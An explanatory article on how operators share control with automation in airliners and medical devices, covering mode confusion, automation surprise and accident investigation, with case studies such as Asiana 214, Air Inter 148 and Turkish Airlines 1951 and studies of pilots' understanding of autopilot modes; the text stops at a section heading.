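# Failures and near-misses between human operators and automation in aircraft and medical devices

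## How people share control with automation, and how failures are investigated

Airliners, infusion pumps, radiotherapy machines and surgical robots do much of their work under automatic control, while a person sets the goals, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. This usually works well, but some accidents are hard to attribute to the person or the machine alone. In these cases, the machine did something the pilot or nurse didn't expect, or the designers relied on a human reaction that never came. Examples include the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013.

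### Supervisory control, modes and mental models

The person in charge of such a machine is its operator, and the operator's work is usually called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explained the term by analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer and adjusts it now and then, while the computer closes the control loop itself, reading the sensors and driving the machinery without waiting for the person. The operator's part is a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic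 closing. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, started from the same five-stage cycle when they studied how 19 software developers oversee AI coding agents, but ended with seven stages.

In shared control, a person and a machine act on the same controls together. *Embodied Supervision* (2024) distinguishes this from supervision, in which the person receives information from the automation but cannot edit its commands. The supervisor can only take over, which ends the supervision.

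A programmable heating thermostat is a simple example of control shared between a person and a machine. The householder chooses a temperature, and the thermostat switches the boiler on and off to maintain it. On many models, if the thermostat is following its weekly schedule, pressing the "up" button raises the temperature only until the next scheduled change, but if it is on "hold", the new temperature stays until someone changes it. "Schedule" and "hold" are modes, states of the machine that determine how it responds to a given input. The word on the display that shows which mode is active is the mode annunciation. The householder also has a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the thermostat works and what it will do next. A mental model of "up means warmer until I change it back" is correct only in hold mode.

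Some thermostats switch to an economy mode when a motion sensor detects nobody at home. This is an indirect mode change, because a sensor value, a limit or some other setting triggers it without anyone pressing a button. Cockpits have many indirect mode changes.

### What the machines do

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold what the pilot has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. An autothrottle controls the engines to hold either a chosen speed or a chosen thrust, depending on the mode. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and the aircraft's performance data. It calculates where the aircraft should be and how fast it should fly, and can send those targets to the autopilot and autothrottle.

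Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, described control of an aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop makes corrections too quick for a person, such as damping the aircraft's side-to-side yawing. The next loops handle moment-to-moment steering and then navigation. The outermost loop covers decisions such as where to divert in bad weather, which Wiener and Curry expected to stay with the pilot. Each loop sets goals for the one inside it, so a single entry in the flight management system can change what several other devices are doing.

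An infusion pump is simpler. It pushes a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse has programmed, and sounds an alarm if, for example, the line blocks or air gets in. Many newer pumps also compare the programmed dose with a stored list of limits for each drug, but they can't check whether the dose matches what the doctor meant to prescribe.

### Mode confusion, automation surprise and being out of the loop

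These three terms overlap in everyday use, and it helps to keep them apart.

Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and acts on that belief. A householder who presses "up" in the evening, wrongly believing that the thermostat is on hold, is already confused, although the room is still warm. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, argued that such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the device's configuration and a device that responds differently to the same input depending on that configuration.

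Automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected, as when the householder wakes at three in the morning in a cold house. Mode confusion often leads to surprise, but a householder who had correctly read "schedule" on the display could be just as surprised if they did not know that the next scheduled change would cancel the new setting. Mode confusion can also end without surprise if somebody happens to reset the machine in time.

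An operator is out of the loop when watching instead of controlling has left them slower or less able to take over, even if they have a correct idea of the mode. In one incident that Wiener and Curry took from a cockpit newsletter, an autopilot was flying an approach when a bend in the radio glidepath, 500 feet above the ground, made the aircraft pitch sharply down. The pilot was fully aware of what was happening but did not react until he had to pull up at a very low altitude. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates a control loop from an information loop, and interprets Endsley and Kiris's 1995 work on out-of-the-loop performance as mainly concerned with information. A pilot can have full authority over the controls but lack the up-to-date understanding of the situation needed to use them.

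These conditions can occur together, as they did in a crash in December 1972. An Eastern Airlines L-1011 was flying west near Miami at 2,000 feet on autopilot while the crew tried to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot disengaged and nobody noticed. The aircraft spiralled slowly down into the Everglades while, according to Wiener and Curry, the captain and first officer struggled to put the bulb assembly back together. The crew believed the autopilot was holding altitude, which is mode confusion, and they had also stopped following the flight closely enough to notice that it wasn't.

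### From "can we automate it?" to automation surprises

By 1980 cheap microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of the cockpit. Wiener and Curry argued that the question had become whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be, and they suspected that cockpits might already be automated beyond the optimum. They also saw benefits in automation, and credited the ground proximity warning system, which Congress had made compulsory in 1974, with a dramatic fall in the number of aircraft flown into terrain. They cited an analysis of one large US airline in which a 3% fuel saving could raise profits by 23%.

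They doubted that designers could eliminate human error through automation. Their strongest example is a Nord 262 propeller aircraft that took off from Los Angeles with an autofeather system, which senses a loss of engine power and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air. The system was meant to keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine after a failure. A broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered it on the right engine, which had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was still driving the aircraft, and people died when the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

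*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate him, but they make errors too, and they leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, mainly checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mostly about process plants but also used examples from cockpits.

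Taking over from automation is harder than it looks, partly because manual skills fade without use, especially judging how much to adjust and when. An expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a beginner again. His corrections overshoot, and he then has trouble telling whether the process is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. Yet he takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over immediately has minimal information to act on.

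Vigilance experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge saw a worse problem when a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and more accurately than people can. The operator cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

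Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own for the paper, and the half-hour limit is one of the weaker steps in her argument when applied to cockpits. Wiener and Curry had already pointed out that vigilance research mostly asked people to detect things like a light, whereas a pilot checking the fuel does arithmetic with figures from several sources. The workload studies Bainbridge cited had mixed results. People controlled a single loop better by hand, but they did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which anyone had named lost skills as a contributing factor, but they had reports from trainers, including one who had doubled the en-route training time for first officers moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. The argument has lasted nonetheless, and Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The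 ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

By the 1990s cockpit automation had far more modes, and attention turned to how well crews understood them. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) made its title a standard term. A year later, Woods and Sarter summarized this line of work and found the risk greatest when the automation acts without having just been told to, the user's mental model has gaps, and there is also weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next. They reported that crews mostly missed the mismatch between their expectations and the automation's actions on their displays. Crews noticed it when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then there might be little time left.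 Woods and Sarter called the mode annunciations of the day "crude indications", and one pilot told them that changes can always creep in unless you stare at the display.

Researchers still disagree about the remedy. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) describes two fundamentally different schools of thought. One measures the individual operator's thinking against a norm, and the other treats understanding as something people and machines build together.

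### How investigators and regulators learn what happened

Much of what anyone knows about these failures comes from accident investigations, voluntary reports and reports on medical devices.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each appoint a representative. A preliminary report should follow within 30 days and a final one within 12 months. According to *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, the no-blame principle and the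 investigators' independence give them the chance to review crucial evidence and reach conclusions about cause.

According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, an airline industry review found that only 63% of accident reports for 2019 to 2023 met international requirements. In March 2026, ICAO acknowledged that governments had ended some investigations early or moved them to other bodies, so the final reports came late or not at all. Its new rules on conflicts of interest and access to evidence apply from November 2028.

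A good accident report is the most detailed evidence available. Flight recorders can show which mode was active and when it changed, often to the second. They don't record what the pilot believed, which is the central fact in a mode-confusion accident and usually the least directly observed. Investigators have to infer it from what the crew said and did, and from interviews if anyone survived.

Hindsight makes that inference harder. Anyone who reads about the Miami crash knows which instrument mattered, and may ask how three trained people could have missed an altitude chime loud enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick up. Woods and Sarter listed questions of this type ("How could they have missed X") as a sign that reviewers already know the outcome. They also distinguished data that is present in the cockpit from data that a busy person can extract and use. *Perspectives on Human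 Error*, a study of how people explain failures, says that stakeholders blame erratic individuals close to the event, and that the search for causes tends to stop there. Both problems affect the familiar tallies of "human error". Woods and Sarter put the share of aviation mishaps with a human contribution at 70 to 75%, but Wiener and Curry had warned that one is never sure whether the label covers only the crew or also controllers, forecasters and mechanics.

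Accidents are also rare. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Nobody has a comparable rate for mode confusion, because nobody counts the flights on which a pilot misread a mode and corrected the mistake.

Voluntary incident reports capture some of those events. In the United States, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe what went wrong in confidence, and in most cases gain some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. The reports are good evidence that a kind of near-miss exists and of how people experienced it, but poor evidence of how common it is, because people choose whether to report and pilots can't report confusion they never noticed. Bainbridge noted more generally that people may report some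 types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error came from. Short accounts can also leave the cause unclear. Wiener and Curry admitted that they could not tell how much faulty hardware, wrong setup and wrong expectations of the equipment each contributed to the newsletter incidents they quoted.

Medical devices have no equivalent of Annex 13. The main public record in the United States consists of adverse event reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, along with malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties, and clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. A report does not establish the cause. "Pump delivered too much" could describe a broken pump or a misplaced decimal point, and often the pump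 has gone back into use before anyone examines it. The record also contains duplicates and misses many events. Because the reports don't show how often a device was used without trouble, a pump model with 500 reports may be more dangerous than one with 50, or it may just be used in ten times as many hospitals.

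## Mode confusion: acting on a wrong belief about what the machine is doing

Mode confusion is easiest to study in airliners because they carry flight recorders. The accidents follow a similar sequence. The automation changes mode, or stays in a mode the crew meant to leave. The display shows the active mode, but the crew doesn't read it or doesn't understand what it implies. They act as if the mode they expected were active, and the error becomes apparent only from the aircraft's speed or path, sometimes when it is seconds from the ground.

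The right fix depends on whether the crew failed to notice the mode annunciation or failed to understand it. A more conspicuous display may help a pilot who overlooked the annunciation, but it does little for one who read it and was mistaken about what the machine does in that mode.

Crews get into the wrong mode in three ways. The simplest is a mistaken selection. In February 2024 the captain of an Alliance Airlines Embraer E190 left the speed selector in manual, with no speed set, before departing from Honiara in the Solomon Islands. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft lost speed, according to AeroInside's *Alliance E190 at Honiara on Feb 23rd 2024, low speed on departure* (2025), which reports the findings of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). A pilot can also cause an indirect mode change through an action taken for another reason, as happened on Asiana 214. Finally, a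 faulty sensor can trigger the change, in which case none of the crew's own actions would alert them to it.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain retraining on the 777, which he had flown for 33 hours. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a relief first officer was observing from the jump seat. The radio glideslope that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Outside the simulator, the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a 777 without a glideslope, and he felt stressed about doing so.

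Air traffic control told the crew to keep to 180 knots until 5 nautical miles from the runway, and they reached that point well above the normal descent path. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change (FLCH) mode, in which the autopilot and autothrottle make the aircraft climb or descend to the altitude set on the control panel. He expected idle thrust and a quick descent. But less than a minute earlier he had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reported that William Bramble, who investigated the accident for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), thought the pilot had apparently forgotten the setting.

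To stop an unwanted climb, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, and the aircraft descended as he wanted. But moving the levers also put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which switched off automatic speed control without his knowing it. In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors disengage from the levers, and thrust stays wherever the pilot leaves it.

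*Automation exceptions and flight path management*, by the NTSB investigator Roger Cox, explains that Boeing designed HOLD to let pilots adjust thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle first, a step that older models required. All three pilots missed the change to HOLD, although the word appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot and the display marked the change for ten seconds.

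Several things help explain why. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that the pilot flying probably did not make the callout Asiana's procedures required when he selected FLCH. The instructor's attention was probably on the flaps then. Bramble added that the training flight had blurred their roles. The instructor was initiating more actions than a monitoring pilot normally would, and the trainee was deferring to him.

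The crew then came close to restoring the speed control by accident. Each pilot has a switch for a flight director, which draws steering guidance on that pilot's display. On the 777, if the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to its speed mode. Asiana crews had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew did something similar, but the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, the autothrottle would have held the approach speed of 137 knots. Boeing's operating and training manuals for the 777 did not mention this effect, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board. Formal models of cockpit automation can search for hidden links of this kind between controls.

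The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the aircraft descended from 1,500 feet to 86 feet and slowed from 169 knots to 109. At about 500 feet, it slowed through the correct speed while very close to the correct path, so a quick look at those two values would have reassured the crew. The warning sign was its descent rate of about 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Asiana's procedures called for abandoning an approach in that state, but the crew continued.

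After the speed fell below 137 knots, nobody advanced the thrust levers for another 28 seconds. Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying at least 24. The pilot flying had a weaker physical cue than usual because he had not trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling back on the column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so the few extra pounds needed as the aircraft slowed were hard to feel. He may have brought this habit from the A320, which he did not have to trim by hand. The instructor called "speed" at 90 feet and added thrust, but the aircraft could no longer climb away. Its tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

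### Why reading HOLD might not have been enough

The pilot flying was wrong about both the current mode and the protection it gave him. The 777's autothrottle has an automatic engagement feature, usually called "wake-up". With the flaps set for this landing, it should engage the autothrottle if the speed stays 8 knots or more below the reference landing speed for one second. His instructors had demonstrated it to him in the simulator. But it does not work in HOLD, because the autothrottle is still connected and does not need to be engaged. Informa Markets points out the paradox that the autothrottle would have added thrust if it had been completely disconnected instead of connected in HOLD.

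All three pilots told investigators they had believed the autothrottle should engage and maintain the approach speed. Many of the other Boeing 777 pilots the investigators interviewed also did not know it could become dormant. A callout of "HOLD" would have given the crew a chance to discuss the mode, but they might still not have realized that nothing was protecting their speed.

Cox found that Boeing's operating manual was unclear about the exception, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed wake-up working but not how HOLD could prevent it. One Asiana ground instructor had encountered the problem himself and warned his students about it, including the pilot flying, but nobody added his warning to the airline's manuals or asked Boeing to clarify the matter. Training is therefore a less certain remedy than it sounds, because the pilot had apparently heard the fact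 that would have saved the aircraft and did not use it when he was busy.

### The dispute over the crew and the autothrottle

Asiana accepted that the crew's failure to monitor and maintain airspeed was the likely cause of the crash, KQED reported. But the airline argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so in HOLD mode. It also complained that the low-speed alert left too little time to recover near the ground, according to AIN (2014). The NTSB largely agreed about the alert, which was designed to prevent stalls in cruise and did not account for the height remaining or the time the engines need to respond from idle.

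Boeing replied that all of the aircraft's systems had performed as designed and that the crew had had "numerous cues", both visual and tactile. That was true. The day was sunny, the runway was in full view, and lights beside it showed that the aircraft was sinking below the approach path. In Cox's judgment, a crew that had pushed the thrust levers to a normal approach setting at 500 feet would have landed safely, whatever they believed about the autothrottle.

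Boeing treats the mistaken belief and the poor monitoring as separate failures, which weakens its argument. People look less often at a value they think a machine is controlling, especially when they are busy with manual work. Bramble made this point about the last part of the approach, when the crew was asking for landing clearance, running a checklist and trying to slow the descent. The cues were present, but the crew's mistaken belief made them less likely to look. Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible had also given its pilots little reason to expect that they would have to control the speed themselves.

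The age of the design supports both sides. AIN's *Asiana 214* reports that Cox told the board meeting the same logic had been in use on Boeing's widebodies since the 767 entered service in the early 1980s. Such long service suggests that the design does not regularly mislead crews, but nobody knows how often HOLD surprised a pilot who then pushed the levers forward and carried on.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director systems as a contributing factor, along with Boeing's inadequate description of them and Asiana's training. It also wrote that the pilot's "faulty mental model" had led him to deactivate the speed control. Robert Sumwalt, a board member and former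 airline pilot, said that the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do, and did not think crew competency was the issue. AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* takes its title from the lesson drawn by Christopher Hart, the acting chairman. Hart's rule is sound but limited, because a pilot who thinks the speed is under control has no obvious reason to step in.

### Warnings from test flights, and what changed

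Test pilots had run into the same behaviour before the crash. In 2010 a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pilot with 500 hours on the 777 was flying a Boeing 787, which has similar autothrottle logic. He started a flight level change, interrupted it to avoid other traffic, and saw the speed decay. He let it continue, expecting the autothrottle to increase thrust, and eventually did so himself. FlightGlobal reported that he told investigators he had not understood the feature either.

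European regulators raised the issue after six validation flights on the 787 in May 2011. They noted that certification rules did not require a wake-up feature, but said a feature that worked only in some modes might seem inconsistent to pilots. They advised Boeing to avoid the exceptions. Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787's manual but did not change the logic. The fix therefore depended on pilots reading and remembering an exception, and the 777 crew in San Francisco had no equally clear guidance.

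The NTSB made 27 recommendations after the accident, and many of those responsible had already begun to act by the time it adopted them. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA for better 777 training, including a demonstration of the conditions in which the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make such systems more intuitive, and for design requirements for alerts that take account of the phase of flight. The NTSB asked Boeing to "develop and evaluate" changes that would keep the aircraft's combination of speed, height and thrust above a safe minimum (Business Insurance, *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*), but did not tell it to install them.

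In its letter to Asiana, the NTSB asked for stricter callouts and more manual flying. It also asked the airline to tell crews to turn off both flight directors on a visual approach when not following them, which would return the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training syllabus.

### Air Inter 148: the right digits in the wrong mode

An earlier accident probably began with a simple selection error. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountainside near Mont Sainte-Odile while descending towards Strasbourg at night in cloud, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report* (1993) describes a rushed change of plan. The crew had wanted to approach from the other direction, but gave that up to avoid a delay and then accepted radar guidance that shortened the procedure.

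The Commission of Investigation found that when the crew began the final descent, the aircraft settled into a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. At that rate, it takes about 45 seconds to descend from the crew's cleared altitude of 5,000 feet to the height of the crash site.

The A320's autopilot could follow either a vertical speed, in feet per minute, or a flight path angle, in degrees, and the pilot set both targets with the same knob. From the conversation on the cockpit voice recorder, investigators concluded that the crew intended a descent of 3.3 degrees. In vertical speed mode, an entry of "-33" commands a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. That number is the main clue that the crew may have confused the two modes. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* presents this confusion as a possible explanation that investigators did not conclusively establish.

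The Commission of Investigation kept several theories open, including an unintended command by a crew that misunderstood the vertical mode, and could not rule out a fault in the control panel. The captain had 8,806 flying hours but only 162 on the A320. Seven weeks before the crash, he had reported another A320 descending at 5,000 feet per minute in a different mode, and had overridden the autopilot to stop it. Neither Air Inter nor the manufacturer could explain that event. His response shows that he was willing to intervene when he noticed a wrong descent, which makes it more likely that he did not notice this one. Mode confusion is still the most natural explanation because the intended angle matches the actual rate.

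The Commission of Investigation's criticism of the display holds whichever theory is right. Airbus taught pilots to enter a command on the control panel, then check the command and its result on the primary flight display. But that display did not show the target value for vertical speed or flight path angle. The commission recommended adding the target value to the display and changing the control panel so that the two kinds of target could not look alike. A month after the accident, French authorities had already warned operators about confusing the two modes.

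### Turkish Airlines 1951: a sensor changes the mode

In the crash of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, the autothrottle changed mode without any mistake by the crew. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, wrongly read -8 feet during the approach. The autothrottle used the height from that instrument and switched to "retard flare", the mode that reduces thrust to idle just before touchdown. Nine people died and 120 were injured, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

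The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked. It kept the aircraft on the glideslope by raising the nose as the speed fell, so the approach could look normal to someone watching only the flight path.

The thrust also looked normal at first. Controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, so it had to lose height quickly to reach the glideslope from above. That required low thrust, which hid the mode change, according to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents. The wrong mode gave the crew the thrust they wanted until the aircraft reached the glideslope and needed power again.

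The crew knew that the left altimeter was having problems, but nothing warned them that the autothrottle was using its readings. Dekker, in a human factors report on the accident, found that no autothrottle indication in the cockpit uniquely identified the retard flare mode, and no failure flag or light indicated the altimeter fault. To learn that the thrust was at idle for landing, the crew would have had to connect an odd height reading on one display with a mode on another. They were also busy, because the first officer was in training and the late descent had left less time for their tasks.

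According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the speed dropped below 144 knots at 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet, the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The crew did not carry out the recovery properly, and the aircraft stalled. They should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet, because it was not yet stable.

DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash* reported that the same aircraft had the altimeter problem twice in its previous eight landings. Those crews noticed the word "RETARD" and the falling speed, disconnected the autothrottle and landed safely, according to Business & Commercial Aviation (2020). A representative of the Turkish pilots' association said that the pilots of flight 1951 could have done nothing to avoid the disaster. The earlier landings are good evidence against that claim, but weaker evidence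 that this crew was unusually careless, because idle thrust had looked right for a while on this approach.

### Near-misses

On 7 November 2014, a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 was climbing out of Adelaide in a mode that follows a stored speed profile. At about 25,000 feet, the captain switched to "level change" mode, possibly to manage the climb through turbulence. The crew meant to switch back but forgot. The ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUR, near Renmark, South Australia* (2015) explains how staying in level change mode led to a slow loss of speed.

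At about 26,500 feet the system switched automatically, as it normally would, from holding an airspeed of 280 knots to holding Mach 0.69, the same speed expressed as a fraction of the speed of sound. But when an aircraft climbs into thinner air at a constant Mach number, its indicated airspeed falls. The stored profile would have held 280 knots up to about 32,000 feet and then Mach 0.77. Instead, the airspeed fell for about eight minutes to 211 knots, just below the minimum for normal manoeuvring.

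As the aircraft levelled off at 39,000 feet, the captain noticed that the marker for the selected speed had reached the amber band on his airspeed display and that a "buffet alert" message had appeared. He selected a higher speed and the flight continued normally. Stronger protections, including a spoken low-airspeed warning and a stick shaker, had not yet activated. The crew mentioned sun glare, radio calls and breakfast as distractions.

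After an event near Launceston in January 2013, Virgin Australia had already begun requiring crews to announce changes in the mode annunciation, according to the ATSB's *Operational event involving a Boeing 737, VH-VUZ, near Launceston, Tasmania* (2014). This rule helps when someone sees a mode change, but the error near Renmark was forgetting to switch out of a mode, so there was no change to announce.

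A more recent event is harder to classify. On 12 February 2025, an Alliance Airlines E190 was approaching Darwin in cloud when its approach mode unexpectedly disarmed and the system reverted to basic modes. The ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025) attributes this to either a synchronisation problem in the system or an accidental action by the pilot flying. The pilot flying neither re-engaged the approach mode nor disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft strayed right and then left of its course while below the minimum safe altitude. It regained the course, and the crew continued an approach that was too high and too fast, then landed without harm. The delay in responding fits mode confusion, but the crew may instead have known about the reversion and been slow to deal with it.

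Five months later, another Alliance E190 turned towards high terrain after taking off from Cairns at night. This was an automation surprise, but the mode was correct. The ATSB's *Landing gear overspeed involving Embraer E190, VH-A2T* (2026) found that the crew had selected lateral navigation, which follows the stored route, and that this mode was active. The flight management system had fixed the position of the next leg too early. The first officer turned more tightly than the system had calculated, which left the aircraft left of the stored track. When he engaged the autopilot, it turned right to intercept that track.

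The captain noticed the turn and told the first officer to go left, and the first officer changed to heading mode within 12 seconds of engaging the autopilot. On two earlier flights of the same aircraft, crews had followed the guidance onto the wider track. Alliance has since upgraded the avionics on all its E190s. Dealing with the turn was also part of why the crew didn't notice that they had left the landing gear down. The captain, whose headset was not noise-cancelling, eventually noticed because the cockpit was too loud.

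## What pilots know about their automation, and how often it surprises them

Accident reports describe crews who got into trouble, so they can't show how well other pilots understand the same automation. To find out, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put 20 airline pilots through a simulated Boeing 737-300 flight. Fourteen already flew the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in "glass cockpits", which show flight information on computer screens. The other six had nearly finished training on the 737-300.

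### The 737-300 experiment

Each pilot flew for about an hour, from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor sat in the other seat and acted as air traffic control, while an observer behind them took notes and triggered failures. Sarter and Woods had already surveyed pilots and watched training sessions, so they knew roughly what pilots found difficult and built tests of those points into the flight. The tests were either events, such as the loss of a radio signal, or questions that the pilots answered in quiet moments.

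The pilots handled routine work well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty changing the route, flying a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. They did much worse in rare situations.

Just before takeoff, each pilot had to explain how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. During a 737-300 takeoff, the autothrottle moves the thrust levers forward to takeoff thrust. If a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, it pushes them forward again. At 64 knots the mode annunciation changes from "N1" to "THR HOLD", and the levers then stay where the pilot puts them.

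Sixteen of the 20 pilots said they would pull the levers back, select reverse thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked directly whether they would also disconnect it, three realized they had missed this step, and two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. The other four pilots included the step unprompted, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen without it.

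Sarter and Woods concluded that 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff. Three more knew the facts but did not apply them, a problem known as inert knowledge. One weakness of the test is that the pilots described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one. Two participants argued afterwards that a pilot with a hand on the levers might feel them move and hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to advance has no reason to guard against it.

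Other answers showed similar gaps. Only five pilots expected to see both "N1" and "THR HOLD" during the takeoff roll. In another test, the pilots had to say how they would get out of approach mode, in which the aircraft follows radio beams down to the runway, if a controller told them to turn and change altitude because of other traffic. Seven knew no way of doing it. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't, such as pressing the approach button again. Trying the wrong one first could waste seconds when another aircraft was close.

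Some pilots had an automation surprise during the flight itself. Eight selected approach mode without first lowering the altitude set on the control panel, and were surprised when the aircraft did not descend. A forgotten altitude setting also surprised the pilot flying Asiana 214, though in a different mode.

Experience helped pilots operate the system. After entering a new target, a pilot usually has to engage a mode that will follow it. Five of the six trainees forgot to do this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots were also more likely to choose a quick method when the aircraft was low and time was short. But the two groups differed greatly on only three tasks, which did not include the aborted takeoff.

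Routine airline flying does little to close these gaps because pilots can work around them. They learn a few reliable methods, switch to simpler modes when things get complicated, and rarely meet the situations that would expose what they don't know. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said after the flight.

The sample was small, and the pilots were volunteers. Because Sarter and Woods aimed their tests at known weak points, the results show how many of these pilots had a particular gap in their knowledge, but not how often such a gap causes trouble on real flights.

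### Explaining a surprise without time pressure

In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe used a questionnaire, which avoided the workload of a simulator, where pilots may give wrong answers simply because they are busy. They described five situations in which working automation did something unexpected, and asked 202 airline pilots to suggest as many causes as they could. They were able to use the answers of 178.

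| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | It met the beam too sharply to turn onto it in time | 83% |
| Ignored a turn command just after takeoff | The system limits turns until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a lower altitude | It was already capturing the previous altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
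| Flew straight on after the pilot entered a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it held its last heading | 29% |
| Missed the altitude restrictions on a programmed descent | The computer's descent calculation, which depends on position, height and speed, could not meet them | 21% |

Most pilots could explain why an autopilot overshoots the radio beam, because a pilot flying by hand can overshoot it for the same reason. Nothing in manual flying resembles an autopilot failing to respond to a new altitude because it has begun levelling off at the old one. The last two cases also depend on data and calculations that the cockpit displays mostly do not show.

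Neither flight hours nor rank predicted how well pilots did on the questionnaire, although their experience ranged from 205 to 20,500 hours. Only 4.6% rated their knowledge of automation as "small" or "very small". This is better evidence of overconfidence than Sarter and Woods had, because they relied partly on comparing their results with earlier surveys. The questionnaire may still understate what pilots know about their own aircraft, since some of the situations did not apply to the types they flew.

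### Whether pilots notice a change of mode

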